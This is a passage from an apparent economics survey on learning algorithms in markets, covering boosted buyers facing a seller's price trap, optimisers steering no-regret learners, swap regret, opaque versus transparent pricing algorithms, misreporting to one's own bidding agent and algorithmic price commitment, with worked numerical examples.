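Cho and Libgober use Adaptive Boosting, or AdaBoost, which the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire devised in the 1990s. It starts by giving every price in the records the same weight. It then repeats four steps:

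1. Find the rule in the class with the smallest error under the current weights.
2. Compute that error, ε.
3. Give the rule a vote of α = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε), using the natural logarithm.
4. Multiply the weight of each price that the rule got wrong by e^α and the weight of each price it got right by e^(−α), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

After the last round, the algorithm recommends the reply with the larger weighted vote at the given price. A rule with an error near 1/2 gets almost no weight, while a nearly perfect rule gets a large weight. If a rule makes no errors, the algorithm stops and uses it alone.

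The fourth step forces the algorithm to choose a different rule. Shalev-Shwartz shows that the prices the last rule got wrong always end up with exactly half of the total weight. The last rule is then no better than a coin flip, so weak learnability guarantees that another rule does better.

The procedure takes three rounds in the trap. Several rules tie for the smallest error in each of the first two rounds, so the table shows one possible order.

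| Round | Weight on 3.90 | Weight on 7 | Weight on 9.95 | Rule chosen | Wrong at | Error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Low only | 9.95 | 1/3 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | High only | 3.90 | 1/4 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | Always buy | 7 | 1/6 | 0.805 |

Votes for buying count as positive and votes for refusing as negative. At 3.90 the total is 0.347 − 0.549 + 0.805 = 0.602, so the buyer buys. At 9.95 it is −0.347 + 0.549 + 0.805 = 1.007, so the buyer buys. At 7 it is −0.347 − 0.549 + 0.805 = −0.091, so the buyer refuses. "Always buy" has the largest vote, but the other two rules together narrowly outweigh it at 7, the one price where it is wrong.

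An equal vote among the three rules would also have worked, since two of the three are right at each price. AdaBoost has the advantage of finding the rules and their votes without anyone knowing the pattern beforehand. It also starts with equal weight on each price, so the trap price counts for a third of the total even though it makes up only 2.5% of the records.

With only three prices, boosting is more elaborate than necessary, because a program that knows the correct reply to each price could look it up. Combining rules is more useful when offers have many terms and most offers are new, because a lookup table has no entry for an offer that hasn't been made before. Cho and Libgober's main guarantee, however, covers only a finite number of offers, and only those the seller actually makes. It is best read as proof that a restriction to very simple rules need not prevent rational play.

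### Estimating the correct reply

So far the algorithm has been given the correct reply at each price, but real records show only how individual purchases turned out. For each price, Cho and Libgober's algorithm therefore keeps a running total of how much better buying would have been than refusing. If the total is zero or more, it treats buying as correct; otherwise, it treats refusing as correct. It then runs AdaBoost on these estimates. Because the algorithm uses only the sign of each total, its designer does not need to know what the good is worth or how likely each state is.

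Suppose the good is worth 10 or 4, as before, and that at a price of 6 it is worth 10 in 60% of cases. Buying then either gains 4 or loses 2, with an average gain of 1.6. The estimated reply is wrong with probability 0.40 after one record, 0.087 after five, and 0.0065 after twenty.

Cho and Libgober prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation falls exponentially. If a seller uses *G* different prices, then after some initial period the probability of a wrong recommendation in round *t* is at most e^(−ρ(*G*)*t*), where the rate ρ(*G*) is positive and depends on *G*. At a rate of 0.01, for example, the bound would be 37% after 100 rounds and 0.005% after 1,000.

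They do not quantify the rate or the initial period, and learning can be very slow if the buyer is nearly indifferent. At a price of 7.5 in the same example, the buyer gains only 0.1 on average from buying, and it takes more than 5,000 records to reduce the probability of a wrong estimate to 0.0065. The buyer loses little from such mistakes, but the seller may gain or lose a lot. In the trap, a threshold buyer gains 0.05 by accepting 9.95 in the high state, while the seller loses 4.05.

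### Why the seller gives up the trap

The algorithm's guarantee holds whichever strategy the seller picks, as long as the number of prices is finite and there are no ties. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. Mistakes during the learning period do not affect long-run average payoffs. Each strategy therefore earns the seller what it would earn against rational buyers, so the same strategy is best against both rational buyers and the algorithm.

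If the seller sets the trap anyway, the boosted buyers learn to accept 9.95, and the seller earns about 1.33 per round instead of 2. Once the seller returns to charging 4 and 10, the algorithm has no better replies than the ones it already gives. This pricing strategy and the algorithm form a Nash equilibrium of what Cho and Libgober call the algorithm game, in which the seller chooses a strategy and the designer chooses an algorithm at the same time.

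In this equilibrium, a single cut-off at 4 would be enough, and the more complicated replies serve only as a deterrent. If a designer saw that the algorithm never used them and removed them to save computing time, the trap would become profitable again.

Restoring rational play benefits nobody in this market. The seller's profit falls from 2.34 to 2. Threshold buyers no longer gain 0.0475 per round, and rational buyers no longer gain 0.0725. Total surplus falls from 2.40 to 2 because trade in the high state stops. A designer who knew the market and could commit first would still prefer the fixed cut-off of 2.05, but AdaBoost does not require that knowledge.

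### Ties, insurance and wages

The guarantee assumes that one reply is strictly better than the other at every price. If the two are equally good, more data may not determine which one the algorithm chooses. This problem arises in the monopoly example, where the seller's best strategy against rational buyers leaves them indifferent at both prices. Cho and Libgober argue that the seller would avoid any price above 4 that buyers might accept, since it loses money on such sales. But the price of 10 in the high state is such a price, and their algorithm buys when the running total is exactly zero. The seller can avoid the problem by charging 3.95 and 10.05, which gives buyers a strict preference in both states. It then earns 1.975 instead of 2.

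In the insurance application, a shipping company knows how risky its route is and proposes a premium and a payout. The insurer's algorithm must learn which contracts make money, given the risks of the companies that ask for them. Suppose the premium is 8, the payout is 100 and the probability of a loss is 10%. The insurer profits from nine policies in ten but loses 2 per policy on average. An algorithm that counted profitable policies would accept this contract, but one that adds up profits and losses eventually refuses it. This takes a lot of data, because even after 900 policies the standard deviation of the total is 900, half the expected loss of 1,800.

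Ties do little harm here because the shipping company dislikes risk. With a premium of 10, the insurer breaks even, while the company strictly prefers to be insured. The company can therefore reduce the payout slightly, to 99 for example, so that the insurer strictly prefers to accept.

In the labour-market application, workers choose a level of education, and firms use an algorithm to estimate productivity from it and set wages based on the estimate. A single-threshold rule pays one wage above some level of education and another below it. This application needs a version of boosting that handles more than two replies, and its designer must know in advance how much better the simple rules do than random guessing. If wages come in small steps, at most two neighbouring wages can tie, so it matters little which one the algorithm picks.

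Cho and Libgober conclude that workers either use education to reveal their productivity or, if that is too expensive, all choose the minimum. With the payoffs in their model, though, a worker who commits to a strategy before learning their own productivity is always better off if everyone chooses the minimum. If half of workers produce 1 and half produce 3, the average wage is 2 whether or not firms can tell them apart, so education only adds a cost.

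### What the result depends on

Because the seller commits to one strategy and draws its prices independently in each round, old records are as informative as new ones. If the seller changes its strategy as the algorithm learns, old records can be misleading, and the guarantee does not apply.

Libgober's abstract for a talk in the University of Melbourne's Australasian Microeconomic Theory Seminar states that no statistical algorithm can approximate the rational benchmark without assuming that the seller maximises profit. A seller who does not care about profit could, for instance, keep choosing prices at which buyers are exactly indifferent.

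The algorithm also needs the payoff that the action it did not choose would have earned. Refusing always earns zero, but a buyer who refuses a car usually never finds out how good it was. In the earlier example, buying at a price of 6 gains 4 with probability 0.6 and loses 2 otherwise. If the algorithm updates its total only when it buys, and stops buying once the total is negative, there is a 0.46 probability that it eventually stops and then refuses a good offer for ever. Cho and Libgober's remedy is to experiment, but they mention this only in a footnote and do not work out how much payoff would be lost by experimenting.

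A seller can slow learning by using more prices, especially if the correct reply keeps switching as the price rises. AdaBoost guarantees that after *T* rounds the combined rule is wrong on at most a share e^(−2ρ²*T*) of the prices. For the three prices of the trap, this bound guarantees no mistakes after 20 rounds, although three were enough. For 100 prices at which the correct reply alternates between buying and refusing, ρ is only 1/200, and the bound guarantees no mistakes only after about 92,000 rounds. Cho and Libgober's algorithm adds one rule per trading round, so this would take almost two years if prices changed every ten minutes. But if the correct reply switched only twice across the 100 prices, from buy to refuse and back to buy, ρ would be 1/6, as in the trap, and 83 rounds would be enough.

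Alon and colleagues describe an algorithm that can be faster. It looks for rules to separate every price the buyer should accept from every price the buyer should refuse, then has to combine them more flexibly than by a weighted vote. By their bound, it would need about 2,000 rules on average in the alternating example. For offers with two or more terms, they prove that weighted votes cannot in general match this speed.

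Cho and Libgober point out that slowing the algorithm down gives the seller only a temporary gain, which disappears in the long-run average. They still propose two remedies in case the seller uses infinitely many prices. One is to sort prices into narrow bands and learn one reply per band (discretisation). This stops the seller from creating new cases with tiny price differences, but a band may contain prices that call for different replies.

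The other remedy, smoothing, adds a little random noise to each recorded price, so that the estimated value of the good changes gradually with the price. The algorithm also refuses offers by default at prices where records are sparse. Without smoothing, a seller could make the correct reply flip infinitely often as the price approached some point. The noise and the cut-off for sparse records shrink as data accumulate. Since prices lie in a limited range, only a small share of the seller's offers can fall in sparse regions. If prices run from 4 to 10 and the algorithm ignores regions with a density below 0.01, it ignores at most 6% of offers. Smoothing preserves a guarantee of nearly optimal replies, provided that the seller's prices are discrete or have a continuous distribution with bounded density.

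The running totals work because good and bad luck average out, but some errors persist. If a shop's records omit returned goods, for example, bad purchases can look fine however many records there are. Random errors can also persist if there are so many different prices that each appears only once or twice. Boosting is known to handle wrong labels badly, because it keeps adding weight to the cases its rules get wrong, including the mislabelled ones. Cho and Libgober acknowledge that their approach may fail if the noise does not vanish.

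### When the data come from everyone's algorithms

In Cho and Libgober's model, one side learns while the other's strategy stays fixed. If two competing sellers both use prediction software, each program learns from behaviour that the other program has influenced. Spiegler and Waizmann study the outcome this process settles into, which they call a cross-validation equilibrium.

As in the betting example, each player's software has noisy measurements of the rival's average behaviour in each state and chooses between a fine model, which treats the states separately, and a coarse one, which pools them. The player then best responds to the chosen model's prediction. In equilibrium, these responses produce the same behaviour that the software measures.

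The fine model is chosen if the rival's true behaviour varies more across states than the measurement errors do. The coarse model is thus chosen only for its accuracy. In *Learning Underspecified Models*, by contrast, Cho and Libgober assume that the seller prefers fewer parameters in order to save computation.

Spiegler and Waizmann prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. As the noise vanishes, equilibria approach Nash equilibrium, provided the software is allowed to use a model that treats every state separately, so accurate data lead to rational play here too. The noise in Cho and Libgober's records averages out over time, but here it persists, so one can also see how behaviour changes when data are never perfect.

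Their formulas apply to the earlier duopoly if demand varies. If each seller's quantity is *A* − own price + 0.4 × rival's price, where *A* is 2 or 3 with equal probability and both sellers know which, the best response is *A*/2 + 0.2 × the rival's price. The Nash equilibrium price is 1.25 when demand is weak and 1.875 when it is strong. If both programs use the coarse model, on average they predict a rival price of 1.5625 in both states. The sellers then charge 1.3125 when demand is weak and 1.8125 when it is strong. These prices vary less with demand than the Nash prices, but both pairs average 1.5625.

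The same holds for any amount of noise and any mixture of models in games with this kind of linear best response. Noisy prediction alone therefore does not make prices supracompetitive on average. The result relies on symmetric noise and software that evaluates models by their expected squared error on new data. With other criteria, the errors that remain after the software chooses a model can be biased.

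When firms choose quantities instead of prices, each firm wants to produce less if its rival produces more, so the effect of coarse models on behaviour reverses. Suppose the price is a demand level of 6 or 12 minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 2 when demand is low and 4 when it is high. With coarse models, each firm expects its rival to produce 3 in both states and produces 1.5 or 4.5, so output varies more. The average price is 3 in both states, compared with 2 and 4 in the Nash equilibrium. Spiegler and Waizmann write that prices also become more volatile, but in this example any additional volatility has to come from the random errors in the predictions.

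Identical firms can also end up behaving differently. In one example where each firm reacts strongly to its rival's output, one firm's program uses the fine model 94% of the time and the other's only 47%. The first firm varies its output little because it expects its rival to react to demand. The second firm's program often misses these small changes in output, so the second firm reacts strongly to demand.

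If each player instead wants to do more when the other does more, several equilibria can exist even though the Nash equilibrium is unique. Spiegler and Waizmann give the example of two teammates choosing how much effort to put into a project. If both programs mostly use the coarse model, the players' efforts hardly vary, so the coarse model predicts them well. If both mostly use the fine model, efforts vary more and the fine model predicts them better. With two equally likely states and normally distributed noise, their equation allows more than one symmetric equilibrium only if a player's best response rises by more than about 0.80 for each unit of the other's action. In the duopoly it rises by only 0.2, too little to produce several symmetric equilibria.

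Spiegler and Waizmann also let the software use a false model in which the opponent's action depends on the player's own. In their example, each player has an action that only lowers their own payoff, so a rational player would never choose it. But sometimes the false model happens to predict better than the correct one, and the action seems to make the opponent cooperate. In equilibrium, players take this action one time in sixteen in the state where cooperation is valuable.

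## Steering an opponent that minimises regret

Cho and Libgober's guarantee for boosted buyers does not cover a seller who changes its pricing strategy over time. Such a seller might charge low prices for a month, so that buying looks attractive in the buyer's records, and then charge high prices until the records reflect them. A no-regret guarantee does not rule this out, because it takes the seller's chosen prices as given.

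Researchers call the strategic player the optimiser and its opponent the learner. The two play the same stage game for *T* rounds. The benchmark is the optimiser's Stackelberg value per round, *V*, where the optimiser may commit to a random strategy.

### Mean-based algorithms

Many common learning algorithms share a property that makes them easy to steer. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, named it. Let *Uₜ(a)* be the total that action *a* would have earned in the first *t* rounds. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if, whenever

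*Uₜ(a)* < *Uₜ(b)* − γ*T*

for some other action *b*, it plays *a* with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if it meets this condition with a γ that goes to zero as *T* grows. With 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, for example, an action that trails the leader by more than 100 gets a probability of at most 1%. Exponential weights, Exp3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest, all have mean-based versions.

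The condition does not depend on when the payoffs occurred. The algorithm keeps favouring an action that earned 500 long ago and has lost money ever since, until another action has a higher total payoff. This makes the algorithm robust to short runs of bad luck, but also gives an opponent time to profit from outdated records.

### What an optimiser can earn

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an optimiser can earn at least about *V* per round against any no-regret learner. The optimiser plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, and the learner gradually finds the best response. In the duopoly, if a seller always charged 1.630, a no-regret rival would learn to charge about 1.576.

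The proof must handle ties, because the Stackelberg strategy often leaves the learner indifferent between the reply the optimiser wants and another. The optimiser therefore mixes in a small share δ of another strategy, against which the desired reply is better than any other by some margin κ. Any other reply now earns the learner at least δκ less than the desired one. Since the learner's total regret grows more slowly than *T*, so does the number of rounds in which it gives another reply. The optimiser loses an amount proportional to δ, which it can make as small as it likes. The argument requires that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

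In three cases, the optimiser cannot earn more than about *V* per round, however cleverly it varies its play:

- **The game is constant-sum.** The optimiser's actions over the whole game, taken together, amount to one mixed strategy. A no-regret learner does nearly as well as the best fixed reply to that mixture. Whatever the learner earns, the optimiser loses, so the optimiser gets no more than it could have secured by committing to the mixture.
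- **The learner has no swap regret.** Group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to a best response to the optimiser's average play, or the learner would gain by replacing it. The optimiser therefore earns at most about *V* in each group.
- **The learner has only two actions.** It can replace the first by the second, the second by the first, or exchange them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two one-way replacements. If neither of those gains is significant, their sum isn't either, so a learner without regret has no swap regret.

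With three actions, a learner can have no regret and still have a lot of swap regret.

### A manipulation step by step

Deng and colleagues show this with a small game. Each cell below gives the optimiser's payoff, then the learner's. The learner's gain of 0.1 stands for a small positive number that they relate to γ.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

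The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expected Bottom would play Mid. If the optimiser commits to Top with probability *p*, the learner replies with Mid when *p* is below 1/2, and the optimiser earns −2. When *p* is between 1/2 and about 0.91, the learner plays Right and the optimiser earns 2 − 4*p*, which is at most zero. Above that, the learner plays Left and the optimiser earns 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

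Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total. The optimiser plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Left's total at the end | Mid's total at the end | Right's total at the end | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
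| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

In the first phase, the optimiser earns nothing but drives Mid's total far below zero. When it switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead after 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now be the better reply, earning 1 per round, but its total needs 450 more rounds to climb back to zero. The optimiser earns 2 in each of those rounds, for an average of 0.9 over the whole game. The average approaches 1 as the learner's gain of 0.1 shrinks towards zero. A real mean-based learner switches actions less cleanly, but the share of profit the optimiser loses as a result shrinks to zero as *T* grows.

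The learner earns 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more, so its regret is zero. However, if it had played Mid whenever it played Right, it would have earned 450, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round. Hartline explains that a swap-regret learner escapes the manipulation because it keeps separate records for each action it uses, so it starts collecting fresh data after moving to Right. Mid looks attractive almost immediately, and the optimiser's payoff drops from 2 to −2.

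The plan also depends on timing. If the game went on past round 1,000 and the optimiser kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Mid. If the optimiser then started again with Top, it would lose 2 in each of the 4,500 rounds Left would need to recover from −450. An optimiser that doesn't know how long the game will last may therefore gain much less.

Deng and colleagues treat the general case as a steering problem. A mean-based learner's next move depends on the differences between what each of its actions would have earned so far, so the state of a learner with three actions can be represented as a point on a plane. Each of the optimiser's actions pushes the point in some direction, and the learner's reply depends on which region the point is in. The best manipulation is the path with the highest average payoff for the optimiser. Deng and colleagues did not find a general method for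 computing this path, but they conjectured that it needs only as many steps as the learner has actions.

### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues had already found this kind of manipulation in a pricing problem. In each round, a seller offers one item to a buyer who values it at 0.25 with probability 1/2, 0.50 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. The buyer knows its current value but has to bid before learning the price, as advertisers do when bidding for ad space. It keeps separate records for each value.

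A fixed price earns the seller at most 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds, and prices of 0.25, 0.50 and 1 all achieve this. Suppose the seller instead allows only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the next 600.

| Buyer's value | Share of rounds | Bids 1 during rounds | Seller's expected revenue | Buyer's average gain at this value |
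|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 1–800 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1/4 | 1–1,200 | 150 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1/4 | 1–1,200 | 150 | 0.50 |

The free items build up a surplus in the buyer's records, and the buyer then overpays until the surplus is gone. A buyer who values the item at 0.25 gains 0.25 per round in the first half and loses 0.75 per round afterwards, so it stops buying after 200 expensive rounds. A buyer who values it at 0.50 doesn't use up its surplus until the end. The seller earns 400, a third more than with a fixed price.

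The seller can earn nearly 600, the full value of the items to the buyer, by offering more bids and timing the free and expensive periods separately for each bid. The same scheme works for every distribution of values, so the seller does not need to know how likely each value is.

This scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never overbids is better protected, but the seller can still earn more than the fixed price would bring. In the same example, the seller can always accept a bid of 0.50 at that price, while rejecting a bid of 0.25 for the first 400 rounds and then accepting it at 0.25. In rounds when the item is worth 1 to it, the buyer keeps bidding 0.50 to the end, because the total gain recorded for the lower bid takes all 1,200 rounds to catch up. The seller earns 350. Braverman and colleagues show that the best scheme against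 such a buyer is a first-price auction (the winner pays its own bid) with a minimum bid that falls over time.

It may be reasonable for the buyer to keep paying more than its value because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, it cannot know whether the expensive rounds are a lasting change or an anomaly. The buyer is also not necessarily worse off than with a fixed price. In the first scheme it gains 0.125 per round on average, the same as at a fixed price of 0.50. It would gain twice as much at a fixed price of 0.25, and nothing at a fixed price of 1.

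### Private information and several learners

The buyer in the first scheme has only two possible bids, yet the seller earns more than its Stackelberg value of 0.25 per round. This is consistent with the result for learners with two actions, which assumes that the learner's payoffs stay the same from round to round. Here the buyer's payoffs vary with its private value, which makes this a Bayesian game. At each value considered separately, the buyer has no regret and therefore no swap regret, but it could still have done better by using what it learned at one value when it had another. If the buyer had stopped bidding 1 after round 800 at a value of 0.50, as it did at 0.25, it would have gained about 0.17 per round at that value instead of nothing.

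Braverman and colleagues build an algorithm that makes this comparison, so the buyer also has no regret relative to acting as if its value were lower. Against this algorithm, no pricing scheme earns significantly more per round than the best fixed price.

In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) extend the theory to general Bayesian games. They confirm that low swap regret for each type (each possible piece of private information) is not enough to limit the optimiser to about the Stackelberg value. They define a stricter measure that is enough, polytope swap regret, which treats a complete plan, with an action for every type, as a single choice that the learner might regret. However, the running time of their algorithm grows with the number of plans, which is already a million with ten bids and six possible values.

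Mansour and colleagues show that, in ordinary games, low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient to prevent an optimiser from earning much more than its Stackelberg value. If an algorithm can have a total swap regret of *R* against some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimiser earns *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the *T* rounds. They construct this game for the specific algorithm, and if the learner has ten actions, the optimiser has 1,024. An algorithm with high swap regret may therefore be safe in a particular market, but its designer would have to know the market to be sure.

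An optimiser who faces several learners can earn less than its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The optimiser earns 1 in one outcome and 0 in the other, but it has only one action, so it cannot influence which they choose. The learners can settle on the outcome where it earns 0 without either having any regret. In a second example, the learners cycle through three pairs of actions, and the optimiser averages −1/3, even though it would earn 0 in every Nash equilibrium between them. D'Andrea proves that the optimiser can still secure what it would earn by committing to a strategy if the learners then played the correlated equilibrium worst for it. This guarantee assumes that the learners have no regret about replacing any one action with another.

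### What the manipulator has to know and compute

To secure its Stackelberg value, an optimiser needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm. If it doesn't know the payoffs, it has to experiment. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that in some games, finding a nearly optimal commitment takes exponentially many rounds against mean-based learners, but only polynomially many against learners without swap regret. A possible reason is that mean-based learners react slowly, so each test has to outweigh the records from all earlier tests. If the first test took one round and every later one had to last as long as all the previous ones together, twenty tests would take about half a million rounds. In these games, a learner's protection from swap regret therefore also makes it easier for the optimiser to find its best commitment.

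Even an optimiser who knows everything may be unable to compute the best manipulation. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives the first result of this kind, for a learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is not a no-regret algorithm. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that the problem is also hard against exponential weights. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to a broad class of mean-based algorithms, even if the optimiser can randomise in every round. Unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), no fast method always comes within a certain fixed amount per round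 of the best possible payoff.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove this by building games that encode the hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. The optimiser must first "activate" points and can later collect a reward from them, but activating two linked points limits the reward. This is a worst-case result for games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, so it offers little protection to a learner with three prices. It also concerns finding the best manipulation, and a seller may be content with a good one. Braverman and colleagues' scheme of free items followed by high prices takes almost no computation.

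In zero-sum games, steering the learner is easy but gains little. An optimiser who best responds to the learner's current probabilities in every round earns close to the maximum payoff. The bounds that Assos and colleagues give for exponential weights imply that, with ten actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, manipulation can add at most about 730 over 100,000 rounds, or 0.007 per round.

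### The cost of protection

A learner can avoid manipulation in ordinary games by keeping its swap regret low, but this slows learning. Hartline's bound on swap regret with *k* actions is 2*h*√(*k* ln *k*/*n*), which is √*k* times the bound on ordinary regret for exponential weights. Guaranteeing the same level of regret therefore takes *k* times as many rounds. In the ten-price duopoly, bringing the bound below 0.174 takes about 29,000 rounds instead of 2,900. If prices change every ten minutes, that is 200 days instead of three weeks. Each round also takes more computation, because the algorithm must find probabilities consistent with the outputs of all ten copies of the underlying algorithm.

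Low swap regret may not help much in the meantime. In an example by Hartline, the optimiser earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner earns, say, 0.01 if it answers Up with Right. All other payoffs are 0. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. But if the learner tolerates a swap regret of 0.005 per round, the optimiser can play Up half the time while the learner always plays Left, and earn 0.5 per round. The learner loses very little, so such slow protection may be good enough for a designer who cares only about the learner's own profit. A regulator concerned about the optimiser's profit would want a stricter standard, and some researchers have proposed swap regret as an audit test for pricing algorithms.

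### Buyers who anticipate a learning seller

The seller can also be the learner. In *AI in Action*, Waizmann (2025) studies a firm that uses Q-learning and faces a stream of strategic consumers, each of whom interacts with it only once. They therefore have no reason to steer the algorithm for later profit, but they try to predict what it will do.

In Waizmann's example, a retailer offers either high-quality or low-quality customer service. A consumer with a defective product can ask for a repair or return it, and would want a repair only if the service is good. The retailer's profits depend on the state of the economy. In one state, high quality is more profitable whatever consumers do, and in another, low quality is. The interesting case is the state in between, where the payoffs (retailer first) are:

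| | Repair | Return |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If consumers could see the quality, the retailer would do best by offering high quality, which earns it 2. If they cannot see it, low quality is more profitable whatever they do, so in the Nash equilibrium consumers return the product and the retailer earns 1. Waizmann assumes that consumers see an imperfect signal of quality. The algorithm tracks the average profit of each action in each state, usually picks the better one, and experiments less often over time.

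Waizmann calls the algorithm transparent if consumers can see the current state and the algorithm's past states, actions and profits. They can then work out which quality it favours. Suppose it favours low quality in the middle state, experiments with high quality 0.5% of the time, and the signal is right 95% of the time. A consumer who sees a "high" signal should put the probability of high quality at only about 9%, and will return the product. The experiment with high quality therefore earns 0, so the algorithm keeps favouring low quality. More accurate signals only delay the problem, because experiments become ever rarer.

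If the algorithm is opaque, consumers see neither the history nor the state. They know only that the algorithm will have learned to offer high quality in one state and low quality in another. If the three states are equally likely, the probability of high quality is at least 1/3 before the signal and at least 90% after a "high" signal. Consumers therefore trust the signal. In the middle state, high quality now earns the retailer an average of 1.9 and low quality only 1.1, so the algorithm learns to offer high quality.

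Waizmann proves both results more generally. A transparent algorithm can get stuck in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, depending on its initial estimates and on luck. An opaque one learns the action that the firm would want to commit to, if signals are accurate enough and each action is clearly best in some state. Opacity can also benefit consumers, who in the middle state get nearly 3 on average instead of 1. Each consumer would prefer to see the records, but when consumers act on them, they stop the algorithm from learning to serve later consumers well. Consumers benefit from opacity only if the firm's preferred commitment is good for them, which is not true in every market.

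Waizmann's consumers know exactly how the algorithm works, so it is opaque only in that they cannot see its data. Opacity makes no difference for ordinary posted prices, because a shopper who sees the price before buying does not need to predict it. Both kinds of algorithm then learn the best commitment. The result matters more for things that buyers cannot fully observe in advance, such as service quality or the suitability of a recommended product.

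Waizmann also compares the algorithm with a strategic firm. When consumers see the history, they can reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Only the strategic firm takes this into account, so it can do at least as well as the algorithm. When consumers do not see the history, an algorithm with suitable settings does at least as well as the strategic firm.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

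People who delegate decisions to a learning algorithm can be strategic too. An advertiser, for instance, may tell a bidding agent what a click is worth and let it bid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask whether users should tell their agents the truth. Accurate information helps an agent maximise its user's actual profit, but what users report also affects how the other agents learn to behave, so misreporting may benefit them.

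In their example, two firms choose quantities, the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report their true costs, their agents learn to produce 1/6 each, and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If the first firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces 1/4. The other agent responds by cutting its output to 1/8, which limits the fall in price. The first firm's true profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031, while the second firm's falls to 1/64.

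An output of 1/4 is what a Stackelberg leader would choose in this market. The false report works as a commitment, and the rival's agent learns the best response to it. Low swap regret would not protect the rival, because it only prevents the optimiser from earning more than the Stackelberg value, which is what the misreporting firm earns.

The second firm has the same incentive to misreport. In equilibrium, each firm reports a cost of 2/5, produces 1/5 and earns 1/50, which is less than if both had been honest. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60. But Kolumbus and Nisan also give a game in which both players misreport and both end up better off.

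Incentives can also be the reverse of what a market's rules suggest. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy in a single round of a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, but not in a first-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that users of regret-minimising agents prefer to give the agents their true values in the first-price auction and gain by misreporting them in the second-price auction. A platform that chose the second-price format to encourage honesty might therefore lose that benefit once agents do the bidding.

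When firms compete on price, they can have an incentive to overstate their costs rather than understate them. In the duopoly, where costs are zero, a seller who reported a cost of 0.13 would lead its agent to charge 1.630, the Stackelberg leader's price. The rival's agent would learn the best response, and both sellers would gain.

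## High prices from committing to an algorithm, without threats

A firm that gives its pricing agent a false cost commits itself to prices it would not otherwise choose. Pricing software can also commit a firm without any false report. A manager who sets prices by hand can reconsider each one, and rivals know this. A firm that installs a pricing program follows its rules until someone rewrites them, which happens much less often than the program changes prices. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, quote software providers' promise that firms can "set it and forget it".

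This commitment lasts only a few months, but in a market where prices change every ten minutes, that gives a rival time to learn how the program behaves and set its own prices accordingly. Choosing a program is then a move in a larger game, which can have equilibria with prices well above the competitive price.

### Rules that sellers can discover and revise

Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, modelled firms that commit to algorithms in the short run, sometimes discover each other's algorithms, and can revise their own. For certain parameter values, every equilibrium gives the firms long-run joint profits close to a monopolist's. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, use a simpler model in which an algorithm lists a reply to each price the rival might charge. The algorithms react so quickly that profits depend only on the prices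 they settle on. Occasionally, one firm can replace its algorithm.

In their example, each seller can charge a high or a low price. Each earns 2 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one seller charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. A seller can follow one of four rules: always charge the high price, always charge the low price, match the rival, or do the opposite.

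Suppose the rival's program always charges the low price. A seller who replies with either "always low" or "match" earns 1 for now, but "match" lets the rival earn 2 at its next revision by switching to a rule that leads both programs to the high price. The rival will prefer "match" to "always high", because the other seller could profit by undercutting a program that always charges the high price. Once both programs match, neither seller can gain by cutting its price, since the other program would copy the cut at once.

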